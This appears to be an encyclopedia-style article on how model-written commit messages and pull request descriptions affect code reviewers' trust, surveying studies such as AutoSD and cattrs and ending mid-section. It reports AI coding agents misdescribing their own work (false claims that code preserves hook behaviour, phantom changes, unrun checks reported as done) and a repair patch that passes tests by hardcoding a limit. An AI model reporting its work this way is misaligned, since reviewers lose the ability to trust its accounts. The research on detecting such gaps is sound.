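# Model-written explanations of code changes and their effect on reviewer trust

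## Code review, and the text that comes with a change

Model-written explanations of code changes are the commit messages, pull request descriptions, code comments and summaries that AI coding assistants produce along with the code. Reviewers, the programmers who check changes to a shared codebase, read this text while deciding whether to accept a change. Researchers and practitioners disagree about how it affects them. A good explanation may help a reviewer find the line that is wrong, but a fluent one may leave the reviewer satisfied with a broken change. The effect may also depend a lot on how much work it takes to check the explanation against the code.

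### What a reviewer decides

Software teams keep their code in a repository, which stores the files and a history of the edits. To change the code, a programmer opens a branch (a separate line of work), edits the files there, and saves the edits as one or more commits, the basic units of change. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (2026) defines a code change as a set of modifications, additions or removals in one or more files, recorded in a commit. Each commit carries a short message.

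The diff consists of the lines that a change adds and the lines that it removes. On GitHub, a website that hosts a great deal of the world's open-source code, it covers the differences between files in the "base" and "compare" branches, as GitHub's *Reviewing changes in pull requests* puts it, meaning the shared version and the author's own. A very small diff, from an invented program that takes card payments, looks like this:

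```
- MAX_RETRIES = 5
+ MAX_RETRIES = 3
```

When the bank's server fails to answer, the program now retries up to three times instead of five. The two lines don't include a reason for the change.

To get the change into the shared code, the author opens a pull request, a proposal that bundles the commits with a title and a description and asks others to look. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) distinguishes the contributor, who submits the change and may describe it, from the reviewer, who evaluates it, gives feedback and decides whether the team should merge it into the shared code. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) describes modern code review as an informal, lightweight and asynchronous process in which one or more developers look over a colleague's change before the merge, each in their own time.

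A reviewer on GitHub can comment without deciding either way, approve the change as ready to merge, or request changes that the author should make first. Approval does not certify that the code is free of defects. Google tells its reviewers to favour approving a change once it definitely improves the overall health of the code, "even if the CL isn't perfect" (quoted on Simon Willison's blog, 2019; a CL, or changelist, is Google's term for a change). The reviewer therefore has to decide what level of quality is enough, with limited time and partial knowledge. GitHub's *Giving reviews* lists sharing knowledge as a purpose of review alongside catching problems early. The effect of explanations on defects bears most directly on safety, and it is also the effect that researchers can measure most cleanly.

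### The text that models now write

Human authors have always been inconsistent about describing their code changes. Pirouzkhah and colleagues cite an earlier count in which 34% of pull requests had no description. Such gaps led researchers to build tools that write descriptions automatically, well before today's coding agents. These agents are AI systems that edit code over several steps and can open pull requests themselves, and they routinely write descriptions. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) analysed 33,596 pull requests from five agents (GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code, Devin and Cursor) and compared how each one writes, including its use of headers, lists and emoji.

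Commit messages and pull request descriptions are the most visible explanations that models write for a code change. Models also write comments in the code, which stay in the file after the merge. When agents finish a task, they write a closing message. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's trajectory, the full record of its messages, commands and results on a task. The trajectory ends with a summary of the implementation and the checks the agent ran.

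Summaries of a diff come from the reviewer's side, where a model that had no part in writing the change explains it. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) lists summarising changes, proposing edits and explaining how the code will behave among the jobs that models now do during review. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026) includes a prompt that requires the explanation to contain at least what has changed and the motivation for it, and tells the model to use tools to look up context. The lookup matters because a model that starts from the diff alone can only infer the author's reasons unless it finds them written down somewhere else.

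### One author for the code and the account of it

Authors have always described their own code, so a human author's misunderstanding can also shape both the code and the message. But an agent changes nearly everything that used to help a reviewer allow for this. Reviewers get to know a colleague's strengths and weaknesses, whereas *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* describes a language model's competence as "stochastic and uneven". A colleague can also answer a question about what they meant. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, asking each of them matched questions about human-authored and AI-authored pull requests. For the AI-authored ones, respondents put less weight on the author's track record and familiarity with that part of the system, and more on the expertise of the person who had prompted the model and on whether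 the change was small. These answers are self-reported and can differ from what respondents do in practice.

Often no person has checked the description either. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) raises the concern that agents generate descriptions without human oversight and so could produce misleading ones at scale. Reviewers may not know that an agent is the author. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* tells readers that they have probably approved an agent's pull request without realising it. If a reviewer asks Copilot for a correction in a comment, Copilot by default uses the same model that created the pull request, according to GitHub's documentation.

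Luo and colleagues describe a case in which the same mistaken belief shaped both an agent's explanation and its code. They had OpenAI's Codex CLI, running GPT-5.5, modify cattrs, a Python library that converts loose data, such as a dictionary containing the text "1", into typed objects. Developers can register a hook, a function of their own that the library should call whenever it builds an object of a certain type. The agent's task was to add a mode that keeps the valid fields of an input when others fail to convert. Partway through, it wrote that it would build a separate path for this and that the new path "preserves custom hook behavior". A second model then reviewed the change by registering a hook that always returns an object holding 999 and running the new code. The code returned an object holding 1 because the new path had skipped the hook.

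A reviewer who read only the agent's sentence would have been reassured about the very point where the code was broken. The output would not have raised suspicion either, because converting "1" to 1 looks correct. When an agent's text and the apparent behaviour of its code rest on the same assumption, their agreement is weak evidence that the code is correct, and so are any tests the agent writes on that assumption. But the sentence was useful because it named a property of the code that someone could test, and the reviewing model's test of hooks exposed the defect. The case fits the hopeful and worried views about equally well, depending on whether the reader tests the claim or accepts it.

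### What changed, why, and how anyone knows it works

Suppose the payment change above arrives with this description: "Reduce payment retries from 5 to 3. The bank blocks clients after four failed retries. All tests pass." Its three sentences are about equal in length and confidence, but a reviewer would have to check each in a quite different way.

The opening sentence describes what the code does, which the reviewer can check only by reading the diff. That takes almost no effort for a two-line change, but for two thousand lines it is all the work of the review. Google's *Writing good CL descriptions* recommends a summary good enough that readers get a sense of the change "without needing to read the entire CL". Such a summary is very helpful to an engineer searching the history three years later, but less clearly useful to the person deciding whether to merge.

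The sentence about the bank gives the reason for the change. According to Google's guide, source code may reveal what software is doing but not why it exists. A reviewer cannot find the reason by reading the diff more carefully, and needs the bank's documentation, the issue (the bug report or request) that started the work, or a colleague who remembers. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale* adopts a taxonomy of reasons that includes the goal and the need behind a change, the constraints on it, the alternatives that the developers discussed and dropped, and the side effects they wanted to avoid. *What Makes a Good Commit Message?* (2022) concludes that a message needs to explain both what changed and why, and accepts a link to an issue report as an explanation of why.

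"All tests pass" is a claim about the evidence for a change. Tests are small programs that run the code and compare the result with an expected one. A reviewer can easily check this claim by running the tests again, and many projects do so automatically on every pull request. It is harder to tell whether the tests would catch the relevant fault. If no test covers a blocked client, the claim can be true without providing any evidence about the risk that prompted the change.

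These elements appear unevenly in human-written descriptions. Pirouzkhah and colleagues drew a list of eight recommended elements from 22 guides to writing descriptions, then had a language model look for most of them in about 80,000 GitHub pull requests from 156 projects, using an archive that ends in 2019. An explanation of the code and a statement of purpose each appeared in 55% of the pull requests, a link to an issue in 45%, and an account of the testing in only 14%. They had to leave "reason" out of the analysis because the model's precision for that element was 0.30 when they compared its labels with a human's on a sample of 100 descriptions. Most of the passages it marked as reasons were something else.

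Models also seem to have trouble writing the reasons for a change. In July 2026 the software engineer Kenton Varda banned AI-written change descriptions from his team, in a post quoted by Willison (2026). He complained that they outlined details he could easily see in the code and omitted the higher-level framing he needed to understand it. This is one engineer's judgement, but it matches what one would expect of text derived mostly from the diff.

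Writing that a check was run is much easier than running it. Luo and colleagues separate an agent's messages, which contain its intentions and claims, from its tool observations, the recorded output of the commands it ran. They note that comparing the two can expose claims that go beyond the recorded checks. Rahman and colleagues ask for review tools that separate generated claims from evidence that a person has validated. Their respondents already tend to rely on their own validation: 55.2% counted their own reasoning through the critical cases as sufficient evidence for an AI-authored change, against 28.5% for a human-authored one, and they relied less on test coverage.

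A description can misdescribe its diff by reporting a change that the diff does not contain (a phantom change) or by leaving out significant changes that it does contain (understated scope). Agents make both kinds of error at times. But an accurate description can accompany bad code. "Reduce payment retries from 5 to 3" would match the diff even if the bank blocked clients after two. A reviewer who has confirmed that the description matches the diff still has to judge whether the change is sound, and may feel further along than they are.

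### Measuring a reviewer's judgement

*Mapping the Trust Terrain* (Khati, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 88 papers and found that authors often use *trust*, *distrust* and *trustworthiness* interchangeably. The review's typical example of a trust decision is a programmer accepting or rejecting code that a model wrote. Experimenters can count how often programmers accept code, so most of the useful measures start with that count.

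Overreliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) pairs it with under-reliance, which means rejecting output that is right. In code review, these errors are approving an agent's flawed change and sending back a sound one. Reviewers make both errors even when a change comes with no explanation, so the effect of an explanation is how much it changes the two error rates.

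An explanation can alter those rates in two ways. It may help the reviewer tell sound changes from flawed ones, or it may simply make the reviewer readier to approve. Signal detection theory, a method that psychologists developed for studying how people pick out a faint signal from noise, gives each its own number. Sensitivity, written d', is the ability to tell the two apart. Acceptance bias is the general leaning towards accepting, whether or not the change is sound; *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the same idea to people who take advice from an AI. The usual formulas, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets them out, become these for a reviewer:

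d' = z(share of sound changes accepted) − z(share of flawed changes accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of sound changes accepted) + z(share of flawed changes accepted)]

Here z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A reviewer who accepts flawed changes as often as sound ones has a d' of 0. The criterion, c, measures acceptance bias. A negative c means the reviewer leans towards accepting, and a positive c means the reviewer leans towards rejecting. (Some researchers count a rejection as the positive response, which flips the sign of c.) The formulas assume for convenience that sound and flawed changes look equally variable to the reviewer, which may not be true.

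A hypothetical reviewer judges 100 code changes, 80 sound and 20 flawed, in three scenarios: without explanations, with type A explanations, and with type B explanations.

| | Sound changes accepted (of 80) | Flawed changes accepted (of 20) | Judged rightly (of 100) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 (75%) | 8 (40%) | 72 | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| Explanation A | 72 (90%) | 13 (65%) | 79 | 0.9 | −0.8 |
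| Explanation B | 64 (80%) | 4 (20%) | 80 | 1.7 | 0.0 |

Without explanations, the reviewer judges 72 changes correctly, accepting 60 sound ones and rejecting 12 flawed ones. The reviewer accepts 75% of sound changes and 40% of flawed ones, so d' is z(0.75) − z(0.40) = 0.67 + 0.25, or about 0.9.

Explanation A raises the score to 79, but d' has not moved, so the reviewer is no better at telling good changes from bad. The score rises because the reviewer has become more willing to approve and most changes are sound. The number of defects that reach the product also rises, from 8 to 13. Explanation B scores 80 and lets through 4 defects. The two explanations have nearly the same accuracy and opposite effects on the defects that reach users, so a study has to report sound and flawed changes separately. Not all studies do this. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible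 AI* (2025) notes that some work skips over- and underreliance and measures only whether person and AI together decide better than the person alone.

The share of changes that reviewers merge is no better a guide. The reviewer accepts 68 changes without explanations and 68 with explanation B, but the second 68 contain half as many defects.

Whether A improves accuracy depends on how many of the changes are flawed. If half of them were flawed instead of a fifth, and the reviewer accepted the same proportions as before, accuracy would be 67.5% without explanations and 62.5% with A. The two are equally accurate when 37.5% of the changes are flawed. This matters when comparing a laboratory experiment, where the researchers choose how many changes contain a planted bug, with a working project, where nobody knows the number. For the same reason, leaning towards acceptance is sometimes sensible,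 and *Beyond AI advice* finds that it improves performance when the AI is more accurate than the person. In the original mix, a reviewer with A accepts 12 more sound changes and 5 more flawed ones, so A is worse overall if merging a defect does more than 2.4 times as much harm as wrongly sending back a good change, which seems likely for a payment system.

Explanations can also make reviewers more likely to reject. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models approve or reject restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error. They varied the account of how another model had checked its work, and whether each piece of evidence was labelled with the name of the restaurant it described. The most elaborate account falsely claimed to have verified the requirement that the recommendation violated. The judges still caught between 99% and 100% of the errors.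 But as the accounts grew longer, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible judge rejected rose from 58% to 96%. Labelling the evidence sharply reduced these false rejections but did not eliminate them. The judges were models, and they always had the evidence of each error in front of them, so the result does not carry over to a tired person reading a long diff. It does make it hard to assume in advance whether a detailed explanation will make a reviewer more or less likely to approve a change.

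An experiment must include a fair number of flawed changes to produce reliable numbers like these. In the invented example, the only evidence against explanation A is the increase from 8 accepted defects to 13. With 20 flawed changes in each condition, that difference is roughly one and a half standard errors, which chance could easily produce. An experiment with a realistic mix, in which most changes are sound, therefore has to be large to detect this harm.

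## The case that explanations help reviewers

The person who wrote a change knew what was going wrong and what the program should do instead, but the diff often shows neither. If an explanation supplies both, the reviewer can compare the code with its purpose, look first at the lines that matter, and test the claims in the explanation. The evidence is much stronger for some steps in this argument than for others.

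### What the diff leaves out

Noller, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Enhancement Issues in Program Repair*, trace part of developers' distrust of machine-written fixes to missing specifications. If nobody has formally written down what a program is meant to do, it is hard to trust that a fix does it. Their illustration is a short function in the C language that copies n characters from one block of memory to another and returns the number it copied. When either block holds fewer than n characters, the function runs past the end. It comes with three tests, and the right answer happens to be 3 in all of them. A repair tool that aims only to pass the tests could produce this:

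```
- while (++index < n)
+ while (++index < n && index < 3)
```

Every test now passes, but the function can no longer copy more than three characters, and it still runs past the end of a block that holds only two. Researchers call a patch (a proposed fix) *plausible* if it passes the available tests, whether or not it is correct.

A reviewer who sees only these two lines may wonder about the 3, but some programs need a fixed limit. Suppose the patch comes with the sentence "Stop copying when either block is full." The new line never refers to the size of either block, so the code can't do this. The description is wrong about the diff, but it still helps the reviewer because it shows what the code was meant to do.

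Reviewers do report lacking this sort of information. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field study at the Swedish company WirelessCar, where the difficulties included too little context and frequent context switching. The study identified automatic summaries of complex pull requests as an opportunity, and false positives and trust as concerns.

There is also some evidence that code without reasons doesn't help much. In *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches* (2019), Cambronero, Shen and colleagues asked two groups of developers to repair defects in C programs and told both groups which line was defective. One group also received five machine-generated patches for that line, one of them correct. The researchers expected this group to do better, but it produced no more correct repairs and took just as long. The developers concentrated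 on understanding the defect and how the patches related to the original code. The experiment had no group with explanations, so it can't show that explanations would have helped. It does suggest that developers spent their time trying to understand the problem, and that receiving a correct patch didn't give them that understanding.

### Where to look, and what to test

On a long diff, an explanation can also show the reviewer where to start. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic generation of pull request descriptions*, describe the benefit as a quick understanding of the pull request "without touching the details". That helps someone deciding which of ten pull requests to open first. But a reviewer looking for a bug has to read the details, so a good explanation should point to the relevant ones.

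Reviewers tend to look where generated text points. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports a controlled experiment in which 29 developers carried out 72 reviews on six Python and Java projects with planted quality issues. Some reviewers started from a review written by ChatGPT Plus. They mostly focused on the locations it mentioned and kept 89% of the issues it raised, but they found no more high-severity issues than reviewers who worked without it. The generated text listed criticisms rather than explaining the change, so the result applies only partly to explanations. The experiment suggests that directing reviewers' attention helps only if the text points to the serious problems.

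The last step in the argument is that reviewers can test a specific claim. They can test the cattrs agent's sentence about custom hooks, for example, but not a vague claim like "improves robustness". A reviewer who finds that a specific claim is false learns that the author, or the model, misunderstood the change, and so has a reason to distrust the rest of the change.

That works only if somebody makes the comparison, which takes effort. *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026) accepts that explanations help developers assess repairs, but argues that developers can't keep up with finding incorrect explanations by hand as the number of generated repairs grows. It proposes a tool, MetaReJ, to do some of this work. The tool rewrites the faulty program, for example into a different program that behaves identically, and asks the model how to fix the rewritten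 version. A correct explanation of how to fix an equivalent program should also apply to the original, so the tool then asks the same model whether it does. One weakness is that the model judging the explanations also wrote them, so it may repeat its own misunderstanding.

### An experiment with explained patches

The most direct test of whether explanations help reviewers is in *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (Kang, Yoo and colleagues, 2023), which compared people's judgements of patches with and without explanations. The paper introduced AutoSD, a system that repairs a bug and records how it arrived at the repair. Kang and colleagues did this work because developers had told several survey teams that they wanted a rationale with automatic fixes, yet a review the paper cites had found 17 human studies of automated repair and none that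 tested explanations from the repair tool itself.

AutoSD follows *scientific debugging*, a routine that the computer scientist Andreas Zeller recommended to programmers. A language model, in this case ChatGPT, receives the faulty function, a failing test and the error message. It writes a hypothesis about the cause, a prediction that follows from it, and an experiment to test the prediction. The experiment either stops the program at a certain line and prints a value, or makes a trial edit and reruns the failing test. AutoSD runs the experiment and returns the real output to the model, which decides whether the output supports the hypothesis. After at most three rounds, the model writes a fix, and the record of the rounds becomes the explanation.

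One patch in the study added a call that converts text to lower case, an edit that looks arbitrary on its own. The explanation gave the reason for looking at that part of the code, and the recorded experiment showed that the program was holding the header "Chunked" with a capital C at that point, which was the source of the bug. One student said the explanation "helped me identify which part of the code to look at".

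The study had 20 participants: eight undergraduates, six graduate students and six professional developers with between 3 and 10 years of experience. Kang and colleagues picked 12 patches that AutoSD had written, six for bugs they had introduced into small Python functions and six for bugs from real Python projects. All 12 made the failing test pass, so participants couldn't tell whether a patch was correct by running the test. Each participant judged six patches, four correct and two incorrect, and saw an explanation for a randomly chosen three. They also saw the faulty code and the test, and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" when asked whether the patch was correct. The researchers determined the right answers by comparing the patches with human developers' fixes.

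Participants were more accurate with explanations on seven of the 12 patches and less accurate on two. Five of those seven were among the six real-world bugs. Review time did not differ significantly on any patch, although participants with explanations had more to read.

Two of the six patches for real-world bugs were incorrect, and accuracy rose on both of them and on three of the four correct ones. This suggests that reviewers' sensitivity increased, not just their readiness to accept patches, though Kang and colleagues report accuracy for each patch and not d'.

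The two drops in accuracy had different causes. On a correct patch for a real-world bug, the explanation made participants more cautious, and they answered that they needed more information. On a patch for an artificial bug, the participants who answered wrongly had accepted AutoSD's reasoning without much scrutiny. People worry that persuasive explanations will have this second effect, which occurred on one patch in 12. Kang and colleagues concede that an explanation may occasionally make an incorrect patch seem more credible.

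An explanation can also help by being visibly bad. For one of the incorrect real-world patches, AutoSD guessed that the program was adding items in the wrong order and tried to stop it at a line that, as the debugger reported, the test never reached. Instead of trying another line, the model began to suggest that the test was wrong, and it ended with a fix that had little to do with any of its hypotheses. Participants rated this explanation helpful only 16% of the time, yet those who saw it judged the patch more accurately than those who did not, because they could see how weak the reasoning was. A tidy summary of the fix that left out the failed attempts would have hidden this evidence.

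### How far the result reaches

The sample is small. Ten people judged each patch, about five with an explanation and five without, so one person's answer changes a group's accuracy by about 20 percentage points. If explanations had no effect and each of the six real-world patches were equally likely to come out higher or lower, five or more would come out higher about one time in nine. The peer-reviewed version of the same work, *Explainable automated debugging via large language model-driven scientific debugging* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), adds a Mann-Whitney U test and reports a significant effect on accuracy (p < 0.05). That test assumes independent observations, but each participant made six judgements, three with an explanation and three without. The result is encouraging, but a second study of the same size could easily come out differently.

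Students and professionals also reacted differently. Ten of the 14 students missed the explanations when they were absent, and more than half were satisfied with AutoSD. Only one of the six professionals was satisfied, although half agreed that explanations matter in a repair tool. Some found the text too wordy. They also wanted it to refer to "business logic" or specifications, the rules the software is meant to carry out. They argued that without this link they would have to verify the explanations rigorously and would still gain little.

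The professionals' complaint shows that the experiment tested only part of the hopeful argument. AutoSD's explanations report how the program went wrong, using values from an actual run, but contain little about what the program is for, which was the information missing from the copying example. The study therefore supports the claims about attention and checkable detail, but provides much less evidence about purpose.

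The study's conditions also differ considerably from those of an ordinary pull request. Each AutoSD patch changed a single function and appeared beside a failing test, while a pull request from a coding agent may change dozens of files. The study compared explanations built on executed experiments with no explanation. Kang and colleagues expect less of text that a model writes about a finished patch, such as a generated commit message, because it isn't based on execution results. A typical pull request description is closer to that kind of text than to AutoSD's explanations.

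No one appears to have repeated the experiment with newer models. The nearest later study is *Show Me Why It's Correct* (2025), which tested iFix, a tool that runs competing patches and shows the values of the relevant variables side by side. Participants finished tasks in 36% less time than with manual inspection and 33% less than with an existing tool for filtering patches, and their confidence rose by 50% and 20%, respectively. This supports showing people what the code does when it runs. But iFix shows variable values rather than a written argument like AutoSD's, and higher confidence is welcome only if accuracy also rises.

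The model behind AutoSD dates from 2023. Current models would probably get stuck less often than AutoSD did on the incorrect patch described above, so reviewers would see fewer wrong explanations, but the remaining ones might be harder to recognise. It is difficult to guess which change would affect reviewers' accuracy more, and an experiment with 20 participants would be too small to detect a modest difference either way.

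### When the model imagines the evidence

Kang and colleagues also tested, without human participants, how much the real debugger output mattered. They ran two versions of AutoSD on 200 artificial bugs. The normal version executed each experiment, while in the other the model made up the output it predicted the experiment would give. AutoSD's instructions tell the model to add a marker meaning "debugging done" when it has confirmed a hypothesis that leads to a fix, for example after a trial edit makes the failing test pass.

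When AutoSD ran the code, fixes with the marker were 12.4 percentage points more likely to pass the tests than fixes without it. When the model imagined the results instead, fixes with the marker were 11 points less likely to pass, and the success rate of individual attempts fell from 73% to 63%.

The records from the two versions have the same format, with a hypothesis, an experiment, an output and a conclusion. A reader who couldn't see whether anything had been executed would have had little way to tell them apart, and in one of them the model's claim that it had finished was a reason for doubt. "All tests pass" in the payment example also reads the same whether or not anybody ran the tests.

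This result is less surprising than it first looks, because the marker in the normal version often just means that a trial edit has passed the test. The marker is also a better sign that a patch passes the tests than that it is correct. Among the bugs for which AutoSD found a patch that passed all the tests, 89% had a correct fix when the marker was present and 82% when it was absent, and this seven-point difference is a modest reason to trust a patch.

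Running the experiments also takes time. AutoSD took an average of 9 minutes and 22 seconds to produce ten patches for a bug, while the same model took 1 minute and 59 seconds when asked to write the fixes directly. Kang and colleagues think the demand for explanations justifies the wait. Coding agents now routinely run tests, so they are closer to the normal version of AutoSD, as long as their closing messages report only what the tests showed.

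### Descriptions and merge decisions

AutoSD's participants judged 12 small patches in a laboratory. Pirouzkhah and colleagues instead looked for signs of useful descriptions in their large collection of GitHub pull requests. They chose projects that had tests and at least 200 pull requests, with at least a third of those from outside contributors, reasoning that outsiders can't rely on knowledge that a core team shares. They included only pull requests that someone other than the author had reviewed.

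The researchers related the elements in each description to six outcomes: whether the team merged the change, how long the pull request stayed open, how soon the first response came, how many comments the pull request received, how many rounds of revision followed, and whether anyone reopened it later. Their regression models gave each project its own baseline for each outcome. They fitted each model twice, once with the description elements alone and once with controls such as the size of the diff, the presence of tests and how many pull requests the contributor had made before.

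Most of the associations were negligible. The clearest exception was a request for a particular kind of feedback, such as a careful look at the locking code. After controls, pull requests with such a request had 1.72 times the odds of being merged, and those that explained the code had 1.21 times the odds. A statement of purpose made practically no difference (1.01). A link to an issue was associated with 1.25 times the odds before controls, but this fell to 1.09 after controls and was no longer statistically significant.

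| Element of the description | Odds ratio for a merge, elements alone | Odds ratio for a merge, with controls |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a type of feedback | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| Explanation of the code | 1.12 | 1.21 |
| Link to an issue | 1.25 | 1.09 |
| Purpose | 0.98 | 1.01 |

These are odds ratios, which make the effects look larger than the changes in merge rate they represent. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. If a project merges 80% of its pull requests, the odds of a merge are 4 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 1.21 gives a merge rate of about 83%, and multiplying them by 1.72 gives about 87%. Together, the description elements accounted for only 0.6% of the variation in merge decisions.

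Developers rate descriptions much more highly than one would expect from these figures. Pirouzkhah and colleagues also surveyed developers, and 60% of the 57 who gave valid responses called descriptions very or extremely important. Respondents most consistently valued the purpose of the change, the reason for it and links to issues, and placed requests for feedback near the bottom. One explanation is that much of the benefit of descriptions comes after the merge, when people search the history. Another is that the outcomes measured in the study don't capture the benefit that reviewers have in mind.

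The study did not measure whether the merged changes had defects, and a description that persuaded reviewers to accept a bad change would also raise the merge rate. Reopening comes closest to a sign of trouble, and it was the only one of the six outcomes not significantly associated with the request for feedback.

Even for merges, the associations don't show that the text caused the decision. Someone who takes care to explain a change may also have written the code more carefully. Core members of a project were more likely to ask for a type of feedback, and their changes may fare better for reasons unrelated to the request. Experienced contributors wrote fewer of the recommended elements, perhaps because their colleagues already trusted them. The controls account for some of this, but Pirouzkhah and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out the rest. Separating the effect of the text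 from that of its author would require randomly assigning descriptions to the same changes, as Kang and colleagues did with their 12 patches.

People also wrote nearly all of these pre-2020 descriptions by hand. Writing one took effort, so a careful explanation was some evidence of a careful author, and it was reasonable for reviewers to give it weight. A coding agent produces an equally careful-looking explanation for every change with almost no effort. Any part of the association that came from the author's diligence would not carry over to the agent's pull requests.

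## The case that explanations persuade reviewers

A description can make a reviewer more willing to approve a change without making the reviewer any better at judging it. People who expect this effect reason roughly as follows. Readers treat fluent text as a sign that its author is competent. After reading a claim about the code, they read the code to confirm the claim rather than test it. If the same model wrote both the code and the description, the description repeats the model's mistakes, so comparing the two doesn't reveal them. And because the description is easy to follow, readers feel they have understood the code.

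None of these steps depends on whether the change is sound, so an explanation that worked this way would act like explanation A in the invented example.

Research on AI advice in general gives the argument some support. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) summarises experiments with AI decision aids in which explanations made people rely on the AI more, whether or not it was right. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites a similar result for incorrect explanations. But a code reviewer can read the diff, so the argument needs evidence from people judging code or technical claims about it.

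### Fluent answers to programming questions

For *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues collected ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The free version of ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5, and 52% of its answers contained incorrect information. Models have improved so much since 2023 that this error rate is out of date, but Kabir and colleagues also studied how readers handled the errors.

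They first compared the language of another 2,000 ChatGPT answers with that of human answers to the same questions. ChatGPT used more words associated with analytical thinking and confidence, while the human answers more often included warnings about risks and side effects.

Twelve people (seven graduate students, four undergraduates and one software engineer) then judged answers to eight questions, five of which ChatGPT had answered wrongly. For each question they saw ChatGPT's answer and a human one, unlabeled and in the same formatting. They had 20 minutes, enough for about five questions, and could run the code and search the web but not use Stack Overflow or ChatGPT.

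Participants failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time. When the researchers asked why, seven of the 12 said that ChatGPT's logical, insightful explanations and readable solutions had convinced them. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, although the researchers found no significant relation between familiarity with a topic and the errors people missed. Participants often missed errors that they could confirm only by running code or reading long documentation.

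Still, participants preferred the human answers 65% of the time and rated them as more correct on average (4.41 against 3.21 out of 5). Kabir and colleagues stress that 77% of the ChatGPT answers that participants preferred were wrong. But five of the eight ChatGPT answers were wrong, so random choices would have given about 62%, and with only around 20 such preferences the difference could easily be chance.

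A more serious gap in the evidence is that nobody judged ChatGPT's code without the prose around it, so the experiment can't show how many of the errors participants would have missed anyway. The participants' accounts suggest that the writing played a part, but people are often unsure why they believed something.

Readers seem to like a model's wording, even when a person controls the content. In *Writing Better Software Explanations* (Obaidi, Kremser and colleagues, 2026), six practitioners wrote replies to software users who needed something explained, some by hand and some with a tool in which a model helped with wording and structure. Seventeen other people compared the replies in pairs and were significantly more satisfied with those written with the tool. They did not rate correctness, so it is unclear whether they would also have been more likely to believe a false reply.

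### Reading code to confirm what it should do

Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, studied 32 university students who had completed one introductory Python course. Each student worked through five tasks. A task began with another student's description of what a function should do and an example of an input with its output. The student predicted what such a function should return for three inputs, then read a function that Code Llama, a language model for code, had written for the same problem and predicted what it would actually return for the same inputs. Half of the functions were wrong, and the researchers had told the students that the code might contain bugs.

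The students got all three predictions right for 59% of the descriptions but only 32.5% of the functions, and they did significantly worse when the function was faulty. Of the 32 students, 29 at least once predicted the same output for the code as for the description when the code returned something else. Zi and colleagues attribute this to automation bias, the tendency to trust what an automated system produces. They think the students worked out what the intended function would do instead of what the code did.

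Inexperience could produce the same pattern. Eighteen students reported unfamiliar Python features, and a reader who can't follow a line of code must rely mostly on the description. Only three said outright that they had assumed the code would work as described. "At least once" in 15 predictions is also a loose measure. Professional reviewers know the language, but they review changes much longer than one function.

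The descriptions also helped some students find errors. Sixteen students said they could tell that some code was wrong even though they couldn't predict its output, and ten of them could point to exactly where it departed from the description. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* cites research in which non-expert programmers used plain-language explanations to understand and fix AI-generated code, especially when the text clarified jargon and showed what happened when the code ran.

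### When the text repeats the mistake

One of the students' problems asked for a function that reverses each word in a list and then sorts the list. Given "cat" and "dog", it should return "god" and "tac". One of Code Llama's versions reverses the words, sorts them and then reverses them again, so it returns "dog" and "cat". Each step has a comment above it, including the unwanted second reversal.

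The comments describe the code accurately, so a reviewer who compares the two will find they match. But the last step shouldn't be there, and the comment makes it look deliberate.

A single misunderstanding can also affect all of a longer text. Kabir and colleagues describe a question about a web page whose "file upload area" was not working. The questioner meant that the upload control did not appear on the page, but ChatGPT answered as if the problem were the act of uploading, with advice about setting file paths, finding the file on the computer and a browser security rule. The human answer was to add a suitable identifier to the upload field in the page's code. All of ChatGPT's suggestions followed from the same misreading, so reading more of them would not have exposed it. The cattrs agent's reassuring sentence about custom hooks failed in a similar way.

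But text that repeats a model's error in plain English can expose the error to a reader who knows the code's purpose from another source, such as the issue that started the work. The comment about reversing the words again may be the easiest place to catch that bug, because the task mentions only one reversal and the code expresses the step in a notation that some of the students had never seen. The risk of missing an error is greater when the reader knows the purpose only from the model's own description.

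Zi and colleagues found that comments had no significant effect on the students' success, though they caution that their sample may have been too small to detect one.

### Judging assertions that a model wrote

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) varied the text beside the same code, which makes their experiment a better test of persuasion than the studies above. An assertion is a line of code that stops the program with an error if a given condition is false. The experiment used postconditions, which are assertions about what must be true when a function finishes. Some researchers have proposed that people review machine-written assertions instead of whole machine-written programs, because assertions are much shorter.

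One item concerned a function that returns the elements common to two lists, sorted and without duplicates. Given [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], it returns [2, 3]. The correct assertion requires that every returned element appear in both lists and that the result be sorted and have no duplicates.

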